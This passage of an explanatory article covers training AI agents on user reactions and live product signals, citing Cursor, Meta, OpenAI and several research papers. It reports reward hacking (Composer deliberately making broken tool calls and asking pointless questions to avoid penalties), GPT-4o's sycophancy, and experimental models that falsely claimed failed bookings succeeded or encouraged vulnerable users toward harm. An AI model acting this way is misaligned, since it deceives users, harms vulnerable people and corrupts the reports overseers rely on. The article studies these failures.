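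These results are better evidence that ordinary replies contain something worth learning, since nobody wrote the messages for the experiment. However, the training data came from other models' responses, and the researchers collected it all in advance, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model keeps learning from replies to its own mistakes. Kleine Buening and colleagues also used simulated users in their test of continual adaptation to individual people.

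### Scores from tools and screens

Wang and colleagues also trained four agents on tasks where the feedback came from software. One used a terminal, one used desktop applications, one repaired code and one solved mathematics problems with tools. In the last two columns below, an agent's reward for each step was either the outcome plus the judge's average rating of that step, as in *RLAnything*, or the outcome alone.

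| Agent | Training steps | Outcome and step ratings | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with tools | 250 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Desktop applications | 120 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The mathematics agent was tested on new problems from a 2024 competition, but the desktop agent was tested on its training tasks, so even its small gain may not carry over to new ones. For the terminal and coding agents, Wang and colleagues report success during training but no comparison with training that omitted the step ratings. These runs show that the software can train several kinds of agent, with up to 128 environments running at once, but they provide little evidence of how much the ratings helped.

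### Placing a hint at the mistake

Cursor used a similar technique to train Composer 2.5, a coding model released in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that one attempt at a task can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, so it is hard to tell from a score for the whole attempt which decision was wrong. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found" and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake hardly affects its final score.

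For such a mistake, Cursor inserts a reminder listing the available tools just before the faulty call. The reminder makes the wrong tool less likely and a valid one more likely. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the reminder towards those with it, for that turn only. The model still learns from the ordinary score for the rest of the attempt.

Cursor also applied the method to coding style and to how the model communicates. It says the training software constructs the hints and doesn't mention users' replies, so this is evidence that a developer finds textual hints useful, but not that users supply good ones. Cursor doesn't compare results with and without the hints, so outsiders can't tell how much of Composer 2.5's improvement came from them.

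### Scoring progress and storing the lesson

*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also combines a number with text, but the agent produces both by reviewing its own episode. The number is the agent's estimate of how much of the task it completed, and the text is a lesson stored in memory for later attempts.

The agent earns a bonus only if the estimate exceeds its best previous average success rate on the task:

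bonus = max(0, estimated completion − best average success rate so far)

In the lamp example, two of the eight attempts succeeded, so the best average is 0.25. Suppose the agent then finds the right order and reads the policy, but refunds the wrong amount. If it estimates that it completed 60% of the task, its bonus is 0.35. Once three quarters of its attempts succeed, the same failure earns no bonus. Like other graded scores, the bonus lets the agent learn from a group in which every attempt fails.

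Half of the training attempts get lessons from memory and half don't, so the agent keeps exploring without them. Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately with Qwen2.5-7B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and averaged three runs:

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9% |
| GRPO with rewards added up differently over each episode | 74.7% |
| The same, with the progress bonus | 79.7% |
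| The same, with stored lessons | 78.6% |
| Both, without training the agent to review itself | 78.9% |
| Both, with training in self-review | 82.3% |

RetroAgent's best result is 15.4 points above plain GRPO, but 7.8 of those points come from the change in how the software adds up rewards. The bonus and the lessons each help on their own. Using both without training in self-review did no better than the bonus alone. The fully trained version beat the bonus alone by 2.6 points, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

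The text also has to be accurate and relevant. When Zhang and colleagues chose lessons only by their similarity to the task, success fell to 70.1%, from 74.7% without lessons. Their better method also considers how useful a lesson has been and tries out neglected ones. GPT-4o judged that 15.1% of lessons from successful episodes contained made-up claims when the agent reviewed a single episode, and 11.9% when the agent compared a success with a failure. When the agent was not trained in self-review, its reviews became less accurate as it improved.

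### When the reply is misleading

In WebShop, the environment reports whether the agent succeeded, so a poor lesson can't change the final score. In a conversation, the reply is often the only evidence of success. The judge prompt in the revised OpenClaw-RL paper includes the agent's response and the next message, but not the earlier conversation, so the judge can confuse situations that the shop would want to treat differently.

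A customer might ask for a refund after a shop's 30-day return window has closed. The agent correctly refuses, and she replies, "You should have refunded me, I have 60 days." The judge can't look up the shop's policy, so it will probably score the refusal −1 and may write a hint to allow 60 days. If the policy is in the agent's own instructions, the agent may still favour refusing after it reads the hint, which would limit the damage from the second method but not from the score.

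A customer may also get the card refund she asked for, then change her mind and ask for store credit. The prompt tells the judge to treat any request for a change as negative feedback, so the agent can be marked down for doing what she first asked. The judge may also score a failure as a success when a customer gives up and asks about something else, because the prompt lists "the user moves on" as a sign of success. The prompt allows a neutral score for unrelated messages, but the judge has to guess which case applies. It may make the same mistake when a customer replies politely to a failure.

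Tool results can mislead the judge in the same way. According to the prompt, a result without an error means the action worked and deserves a positive score. If the agent refunds $130 for the $40 lamp and the refund tool reports success, the agent gets +1.

An irrelevant reply should do less harm when the model is given the reply itself, because a question like "what time do you close?" hardly changes the probability the model assigns to its earlier answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues report, based on selected examples, that their method is robust to such replies.

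Hostile replies are harder to dismiss, since they can be relevant and clearly written. The homework experiment updated the model after every 16 samples. At that rate, one persistent customer of a small shop could supply an entire batch of false corrections. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading or malicious replies could poison the training, but their simulated users complain honestly, plainly and consistently, so the experiments don't test this.

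A program or an employee could compare a written hint, such as "allow refunds for 60 days", with the shop's policy before the model trains on it, which is impossible with a bare −1. The shop would need to keep its own copies of the hints, though, because OpenClaw-RL deletes its log files at every weight update.

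## Live products updated from user signals

Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw-RL only on simulated users. Cursor trains its models on the behaviour of real programmers and releases the updated models to them within hours. It has described two such systems, Tab and Composer, in short blog posts that give results but not the data behind them.

### Tab and the price of a bad suggestion

Tab predicts a programmer's next change as she types, and she can press the Tab key to accept the suggestion or ignore it. Tab is hardly an agent, since it makes one small suggestion at a time, but its score is a clear example of how a designer can use people's responses to shape a model's behaviour.

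A wrong suggestion is distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), give an example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected score of a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion therefore has a positive average score only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted scores 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance scores −0.15. The threshold is the penalty divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty, so setting the two equal gives a threshold of 50%. Cursor's real score also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

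In 2022, GitHub's Copilot used a separate small model to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trains the Tab model itself to withhold suggestions. The training method needs on-policy data, which comes from the version of the model being updated. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which provides plenty of data to average over.

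The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and users would accept 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. Neither figure shows whether the accepted code worked.

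### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is a full coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor first trains it in simulated coding environments, but it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a further stage that uses real sessions. One cycle takes about five hours:

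1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts them into scores.
3. The training software updates the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to look for regressions.
5. If it finds no significant ones, it releases the new version and starts again.

The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. Even so, the scores are noisy, and each update needs a large batch.

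In the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about what the model did. He called live training inefficient, partly because many processors sit idle while Cursor waits for fresh data. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of the infrastructure, added that a failed attempt matters more with a real user than in a simulation. The model therefore has to be good before live training starts, or nobody will use it enough to provide feedback.

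#### What the release check covers

One of the tests in step 4 is CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, and the requests are much shorter and vaguer. Cursor separately tests how the model handles ambiguous requests.

These tests should catch a sudden failure, but a slow decline is harder to detect. A company that releases a version every five hours makes about 34 releases a week. If each version were 0.1 points worse than the last, the drop between consecutive versions would be easy to miss, but the model would lose 3.4 points in a week. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline. Cursor doesn't say which comparison it uses.

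#### The published results

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor doesn't report sample sizes, confidence intervals or how long the test ran, and no outsider has checked the results. It also doesn't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points.

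Chance is probably a smaller concern than the choice of measures. If 80% of edits persisted before and the gain is relative, about 3,800 independent edits per version would make the gain equal to two standard errors, and Cursor has far more data than that. The first two measures resemble the signals Cursor trains on. An agent could also raise the share of edits that persist by attempting only easy ones, and at one point Composer began to do something very similar.

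### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples received no negative score.

Training can encourage a behaviour that never appears in the training data. If the update is proportional to the score, discarding an example has the same effect as scoring it zero. Failed ordinary attempts get negative scores and become less likely, which makes the alternatives, including broken calls, more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

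In the other exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its score came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if she rejects it, while a question earns 0. An edit with probability p of being kept earns 2p − 1 on average, so asking scores higher whenever p is below 50%, even if the question is pointless.

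The next table compares this rule with one that scores the edit that follows the question and subtracts 0.2 for the user's time. All the numbers are invented.

| Request | Chance of success now | Chance after asking | Score for editing now | Score for asking, first rule | Score for asking, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 40% | 90% | −0.2 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Clear but hard | 40% | 40% | −0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
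| Easy | 90% | 90% | +0.8 | 0 | +0.6 |

Under the first rule, the agent asks about both the ambiguous request and the hard one, while under the second it asks only about the ambiguous request, where the answer helps.

Tab also gets a score of zero when it suggests nothing. This works well for Tab because the programmer didn't ask for a suggestion and loses little without one. But if an agent does nothing, the person who gave it a task is still waiting for the result.

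In this simplified example, the agent would keep making edits that had better than even odds. Cursor says that a quirk in its actual score, which it doesn't explain, meant the incentive never reversed, and that the editing rate would have fallen sharply without a correction. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the score.

### Do real users expose exploits?

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to scoring can contain a flaw. But they also argue that cheating is harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Each exploit then helps developers find a flaw in the training system.

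Cursor's two examples support this only weakly. Cursor says it caught the clarifying questions through monitoring rather than complaints, and it doesn't say how it found the broken calls. While it was discarding the examples with broken calls, a user's annoyance at one couldn't affect the score. Cursor also says that a higher score means a better model if the score truly captures what users want, but exploits exist because the score doesn't. Developers can also find exploits in simulations, as Xiaomi did with its hack agent before training.

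Better evidence comes from Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before releasing a version, the team used a reward model to predict whether it was better than the last. The reward model scored version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on user conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in a seven-day test on real users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, which showed that training had exploited the reward model. There had been a warning before release, because the win rate on internal conversations was only 43.7%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a danger sign.

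Seven of the eight versions Meta released to the public raised engagement, by up to 19.4%. But because Meta's aim was engagement, its live tests measured only whether people chatted more, not whether the extra conversation was good for them.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, makes the same argument as Cursor for replacing a reward model with live feedback. Watch time rose by 0.610% with live feedback and 0.537% with the reward model. Both the training signal and the test rely on viewing behaviour, so the small difference can't show that the system became harder to exploit.

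### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and real users rewarded this behaviour. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of such signals. The update also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

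Suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.6 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, the honest answer wins by 0.2. If users' ratings are added with equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.4, even though nothing is wrong with the main signal.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and a live trial with a small number of users found that they liked the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and launched it, a decision it later called wrong.

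OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good.

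This timetable would be awkward for a product on Cursor's five-hour update cycle. If a problem took two days to notice, the company would have produced nine or ten versions by then, each trained partly on users' reactions to the faulty ones before it. It would need to keep old versions and know which was the last good one.

### Experiments on optimising for approval

Several months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had described a more extreme version of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they trained Llama 3 8B on positive and negative ratings from simulated users.

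In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead.

In another setting, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted by things such as drugs or violence. Most users rated responsible advice highly, but some, whom Williams and colleagues call gameable, gave high ratings when the model encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them to give in, while still advising everyone else responsibly.

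This kind of harm doesn't show up in average ratings. If 2% of users are gameable, encouraging everyone would earn bad ratings from the other 98%, but encouraging only the gameable users raises the average score slightly. An auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no gameable users. The model trained with 2% gameable users looked no different from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

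The remedies were disappointing. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the safety scores but had little effect on the therapist, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using a judge model to remove harmful conversations from training stopped the false booking claims, but the model being trained then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues deliberately chose settings where they expected trouble. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) later adapted three of the settings in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, training 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO. Half the simulated users were gameable. Larger models exploited them less in the therapy setting, but more when acting as a general chatbot that gave advice or discussed politics. The therapy prompt stated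 that the model was a therapist and described the user's vulnerability, whereas in the advice setting the model had to infer from the user's writing that she wanted approval. Larger models were better at this inference.

Safety training provided some protection. In the therapy setting, two models without it exploited gameable users far more than safety-trained models of the same size did. But a model's behaviour before training and most safety benchmarks were poor predictors of what it would learn.

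Eshuijs and colleagues also point out that the training methods differ. GRPO compares several answers to one prompt, so it mostly reinforces what the model already tends to say. Williams and colleagues took one answer to each of 160 prompts and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so a rare but highly rated answer could have a large influence. A live product also generates one answer per request. If it trains mainly on the strongest reactions, it may be closer to the older and more worrying experiment by Williams and colleagues.

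### Feelings and consequences

A satisfied user and a finished task often go together, which is why approval is useful as a score at all. The booking experiment separates them completely, since the user is happy and has no ticket. Signals from live products differ in how directly they record what happened:

| Signal | What it records | How bad work can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | A feeling about an answer | The answer flatters the user |
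| No dissatisfied follow-up | The absence of an expressed feeling | The user gives up quietly |
| Pressing Tab | A quick judgement before the code runs | The code looks right but has a bug |
| Continuing a chat | Interest | The chat is absorbing but harmful |
| An edit that stays | A consequence, though a weak one | Nobody has looked at the code again |
| A completed sale | A consequence | The seller misled the customer |

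Follow-up messages are hard to learn from even when the complaint is genuine. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that training on what users had complained about helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Meta also found user signals too noisy to serve as its main reward, so it relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences. It used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help select training examples.

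*Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests learning from purchases, returns, edits, repeated requests and cancellations, though it warns that behaviour is biased too. Combining these signals would help. For example, a sales agent that misleads a customer earns a good score when the customer buys, but a return a week later would reveal the problem.

*SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system that ranks potential customers for human sales staff and learns from which of them buy. Its trial lasted 160 days, which is unusually long for a test of a score based on real outcomes. Compared with a control group, sales conversions rose by 4.7% in one Chinese province (p = 0.047, a marginal result) and 8.7% in another (p = 0.002). Because the system only chooses whom to call, it has much less opportunity to mislead anyone than an agent that talks to customers.

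A company can also measure users' behaviour once and build the result into the score before release. Cognition and Applied Compute did this for a tool that looks for bugs in new code, as Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing SWE-Check*. The companies recorded how long early users waited before switching away, then penalised slow answers according to the share of users who would already have left. When they applied this penalty from the start, the model became very fast but missed real bugs. They got a better model by first training it to find bugs and adding the penalty later.

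### Longer tasks

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects agents to take on longer jobs in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. Agents would then get fewer scores, but Cursor expects each to be clearer because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

A clear verdict on the whole job still doesn't show which step went wrong. Cursor addresses this problem in Composer 2.5 with inserted hints. Longer jobs can also outlast the five-hour cycle. By the time a user judges an eight-hour job, Cursor may have replaced the version that started it, in which case the score is no longer on-policy. Cassano said Cursor is still trying to shorten the cycle while it works out the best training settings, but will eventually have to lengthen it again.

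## Small models trained nightly on user reactions

Cursor can average over the reactions of many programmers, but a small model on someone's phone has only one user to learn from, ideally without sending her messages off the device. In *Learning through Discernment*, Sirisilp Kongsilp simulated this situation in 127 runs, some covering a year of daily work. The models, versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, worked by day and trained each night on the attempts that a scorer had accepted.

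### The nightly loop

Most of the runs used a reduced version of WebShop, the simulated online shop from the RetroAgent experiments, with 1,000 products. The agent gets a request, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and searches and clicks until it buys something or has taken 15 steps. It attempts 30 requests a day. A simulated user reacts to each attempt, and the scorer selects which attempts become lessons. At night, the software fine-tunes a LoRA adapter to imitate the new lessons and recent earlier ones. A regular exam on 50 other requests measures progress. Its score, from 0 to 100, is the average reward for how well the agent's purchases match the requests.

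This is the filtering method described earlier, so a rejected attempt does not by itself become a negative example. On WebShop, however, the agent usually gets one retry after a rejection, with the user's comment as a hint. If the scorer accepts the retry, the agent trains on it and also trains to prefer it to the failed attempt.

Kongsilp first compared four scorers and a control, with five runs of 14 days each (one self-judging run crashed):

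| Scorer | When it accepts an attempt | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own reward is at least half the maximum | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The simulated user chose to praise the result | 41.6 |
| Self-judgement | The agent reviews its steps and purchase and calls them good | 27.0 |
| Self-judgement with the user's words | The same, but the agent also reads the user's reply | 23.1 |
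| None (no training) | Never | 14.2 |

The stated verdict uses the type of reaction the simulated user chose, so it can't misread the wording. This makes it an ideal that no real product could match. It never accepted a failure, but it produced at most seven lessons per run in two weeks. Three of its runs reached 54 to 61, and the other two stayed between 14 and 19.

### What the agents learned and lost

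With the true outcome as the scorer, the average exam score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. Nearly all of this gain came from learning to finish a purchase by pressing "Buy Now", rather than from choosing better products. Before training, the agent bought something on only 19% of the exam requests, and its purchases averaged 67 points, which gives an overall score of 13. After two weeks, it bought something on 99% of them, and its purchases averaged 63 points.

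The self-judging agents learned this almost as fast. On day 7 they averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, but by day 14 all nine runs had fallen below their day-7 scores. To see whether the decline was temporary, Kongsilp ran five more agents that judged themselves with the user's words for a year. Their average score reached 52 in the first week, but within two weeks it fell to 15, no better than before training. After a year it was 5, and three of the five agents scored zero. A single run with the true outcome ended the year at 61.

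Protecting what the models had already learned didn't prevent the decline. Four adapter designs, including two that froze older adapters and added new ones, scored between 46 and 53 on day 7 and between 26 and 38 on day 14.

Between 17% and 47% of the lessons that self-judging agents accepted were failures. These failures probably contributed to the decline, but an agent's share of failures was only weakly related to its final score. Another possible cause is that nightly training changes an agent's judgement along with its behaviour, so its standards can drift.

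### Thanks for trying

To avoid that drift, Kongsilp used a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model as the scorer and kept it frozen during each run. The scorer receives the user's request, her next move and her words, but not what the agent did. It rates the attempt 100, 80, 20 or 0, or gives no rating if the reaction is unclear. Attempts rated 100 or 80 become lessons.

| Reader | How it learned to rate reactions | Simulated users | Scores on day 14 |
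|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset reader | Satisfaction labels from one collection of chats | Plain-spoken | 34 to 59 in four runs, 6 in one |
| Teacher-labelled reader | Labels from a 32-billion-parameter model | Realistic | 55 and 57 in two runs, 0 to 3 in three |
| Two-question reader | New labels, and it first asks whether the reaction is a clear verdict | Realistic | 53 to 60 in four runs, 0 in one |

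The plain-spoken users either said nothing or said directly whether the purchase was right. The realistic users gave up about half the time when the agent bought nothing, and some were gracious about it.

In one run with the teacher-labelled reader, the agent failed to buy the loafers. The user replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader rated the attempt 100, with 92% confidence, so the agent trained that night on an episode in which it bought nothing. Three of the five runs trained on one to three such episodes on the first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

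They may have stayed there because they kept learning from failures that the reader mistook for successes. If an agent buys nothing in 30 attempts, roughly 15 users give up. In a test on recorded reactions, the teacher-labelled reader mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for approval. At that rate it would accept two or three more failures every day, and with no purchases there would be no genuine praise to balance them. Failures made up at least 96% of what these three agents learned from.

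The training method made matters worse by treating each step as a separate example. A failed attempt that used all 15 steps therefore counted about five times as much as a three-step purchase. Kongsilp repeated the experiment, weighting each lesson equally and waiting for five new lessons before training, but two of five runs still collapsed.

The two-question reader gives no rating to thanks for the effort, sarcasm, silence or a reluctant "I guess that'll do". It mistook only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for approval, but it accepted just 59% of plain statements of satisfaction, compared with 70%. A larger reader wouldn't necessarily do better. When the 32-billion-parameter model wrote sample reactions and then labelled them, it labelled about half of the politely unhappy replies and about half of the sarcastic ones as approval.

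### Good lessons, but too few

Four of the five runs with the two-question reader came close to the true-outcome runs on day 14. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single user who gave up politely on the first night. Kongsilp then extended all the runs to 60 days. The four successful agents' scores fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, while the true-outcome agents still averaged 62.

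Bad lessons can't easily explain this decline, since only 2% to 10% of the lessons were failures. But the reader accepted just 10% to 13% of these agents' successes, so they had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the true-outcome agents.

Kongsilp doesn't know why the agents faded. The lessons may have become stale. Each night's training reuses roughly the last 40 to 50 lessons. The oldest of these is about two days old if there are 20 new lessons a day, but about three weeks old if there are only two, and by then the agent has trained on it some 20 times. Old answers caused more forgetting than fresh ones in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so this could be the same problem.

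However, the agents with the dataset reader had even fewer lessons and kept most of their gains for two weeks, though nobody followed them for longer. Kongsilp suggests limiting a true-outcome agent to two lessons a day. If it also declines, having so few lessons is enough to cause the decline. If it doesn't, the most likely causes would be the reader's few remaining mistakes or its choice of lessons.

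### When the customer can't see what happened

WebShop's simulated users always knew whether the purchase was right. A final experiment used τ²-bench, where the agent works as a customer service representative and success depends on a database the customer never sees. Gemini 3 Flash played the customers. Agents of both sizes handled 30 airline and retail conversations a day for 30 days, with three runs for each combination of model size and scorer.

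In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to cancel all her upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said, "That is all I needed." The two-question reader rated the attempt 100, with 99% confidence. The rating matched her reaction, but she was wrong about what had happened. Across the experiment, 80% of the conversations the reader accepted were failures.

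The same thing could happen with the cracked lamp. If the agent sends the $40 to the wrong card and says the refund is on its way, the customer will probably thank it. She can't find out about the mistake until she checks her statement.

Before the runs began, Kongsilp had the reader rate 292 conversations by untrained models. Its acceptance rates give the Youden index, J, for the two domains the agents would practise:

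| Domain | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6% | 30% | −0.24 |
| Retail | 50% | 6% | +0.44 |

These values are rough, because the reader accepted only 34 conversations, including some in a third domain. A negative J is still plausible for the airline, because some of its tasks require the agent to refuse a request. Refusing can disappoint the customer, while breaking the rules may leave her happy.

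Rad and colleagues' formula, under which an agent should get worse when J is negative and better when J is positive, describes reinforcement learning, in which rejected attempts become less likely. Here, rejected attempts had no effect because τ²-bench has no retries. The agent imitated what the reader accepted, so the makeup of the accepted set matters more than J.

If an agent succeeds in 11% of retail conversations, as the larger model did at the start, then out of every 100 conversations the reader would accept about 5.5 of the 11 successes and 5.3 of the 89 failures. Half of the lessons would be failures, despite the positive J. For an airline agent with a 25% success rate, the reader would accept 1.5 successes and 22.5 failures per 100 conversations, so 94% of the lessons would be failures. The retail lessons could still help in principle, since half of them are successes, compared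 with 11% of the agent's own attempts. But the agent trained a single adapter on both domains, so bad airline lessons could also harm its retail work.

### Correct lessons from one domain

The table shows the share of test tasks that each agent completed before and after the 30 days. The agents never practised telecom.

| Model and scorer | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
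| 1.7B, customer reactions | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 23% → 4% |
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 23% → 13% |
| 0.6B, customer reactions | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% | 21% → 15% |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% | 21% → 13% |

Customer reactions did the most damage to the larger model. Kongsilp says the smaller one survived because it learned little, but this is unconvincing, since it learned from 212 conversations, nearly as many as the larger model's 232.

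More surprisingly, the true-outcome agents also got worse overall, although all their lessons had passed the benchmark's check. About three quarters of those lessons came from the airline domain, where small models succeed more often than in retail, which requires between 4 and 16 correct tool calls for a success. Filtering therefore gives an agent the most practice at what it can already do. In the shop, an agent that handles delivery questions well and refunds badly would train mostly on delivery questions.

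The scores may also have overstated how useful the airline lessons were. An agent can pass many of τ²-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing. If many of the accepted conversations were easy refusals, training could have taught the agent to do less, which might help explain the losses on telecom. Kongsilp didn't test this explanation, or whether balancing the lessons across domains would help.

The retail and airline changes in the true-outcome runs are small enough to be noise. The telecom drop is more convincing because scores fell in all six of those runs, and by more than 10 points in four. But there was no untrained control, so all these changes are relative to each agent's first exam.

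### How much the failed lessons explain

Across 97 WebShop runs, agents with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14 (rank correlation −0.81, or −0.61 without the true-outcome runs). Both correlations are partly circular, because an agent that has stopped buying can produce only failures, so a collapse also raises the share of failures among its lessons.

The first night is a better test because all the agents start at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a reader, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 collapsed, although one never learned anything and stayed at 6. This comparison still isn't a controlled experiment. Five of the six collapses involved the teacher-labelled reader, which would have kept accepting failures on later nights. A cleaner test would add one failed episode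 to the first night of some true-outcome runs and leave the others unchanged.

Another problem is that agents got retries with every scorer except the true outcome, and the retries added an extra kind of training. When a self-judging agent wrongly accepted a retry, it learned to prefer one failure to another, or possibly a failure to a success. The retries might therefore explain part of its decline, and Kongsilp didn't run self-judging agents without them. But the agents with readers also had retries, and many held their gains for two weeks, so retries alone don't lead to a quick decline.

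The two-question reader's test on WebShop reactions was not fully independent either. Kongsilp designed the realistic users, saw how they misled the teacher-labelled reader, and then put a reply almost identical to the one about the loafers into the guide for labelling the new reader's training data. The customer service experiment avoids this problem because its customers came from an existing benchmark.

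With only three to five runs per condition, one collapse can also change a result. On day 14, the difference between the two-question reader and the true outcome was not significant in a t-test of the averages (p = 0.19), but it was significant in a rank test (p = 0.01).

### How real people react

Real customers can also be wrong about what an agent has done. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in an older version of the benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the episodes that failed the database check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the episodes that passed.

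If the database check is always right, these figures give a J of about −0.04, so people's verdicts would be useless for telling successes from failures. The true value is probably higher, because the check has known errors and some participants may have counted a correct refusal as a failure. The participants were also playing a role, whereas a real customer would eventually notice that her refund hadn't arrived.

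Real people are less polite than simulated ones, so Kongsilp's simulated users may exaggerate the problem of users giving up graciously. Zhou and colleagues found polite words in 15.3% of people's messages, compared with 49.0% when GPT-4o played the customer. Using a more capable model may not solve this, because Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants make worse simulated users. Even an impolite customer may thank an agent, though, if she can't see that it failed.

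An agent that learns only from its successes could also get more practice with the customers it already serves better, much as Kongsilp's agents got more practice with airline tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent with people in four countries on 18 retail tasks. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

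Complaints may be more useful than thanks. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations and asked models to revise the original answers, with and without the feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the user's problem 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

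They also offer an explanation for earlier results, such as Liu and colleagues' finding that feedback often doesn't help on complex questions. If the judge model misses an improvement, the feedback that led to it looks useless. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, a judge model preferred it 34% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's.

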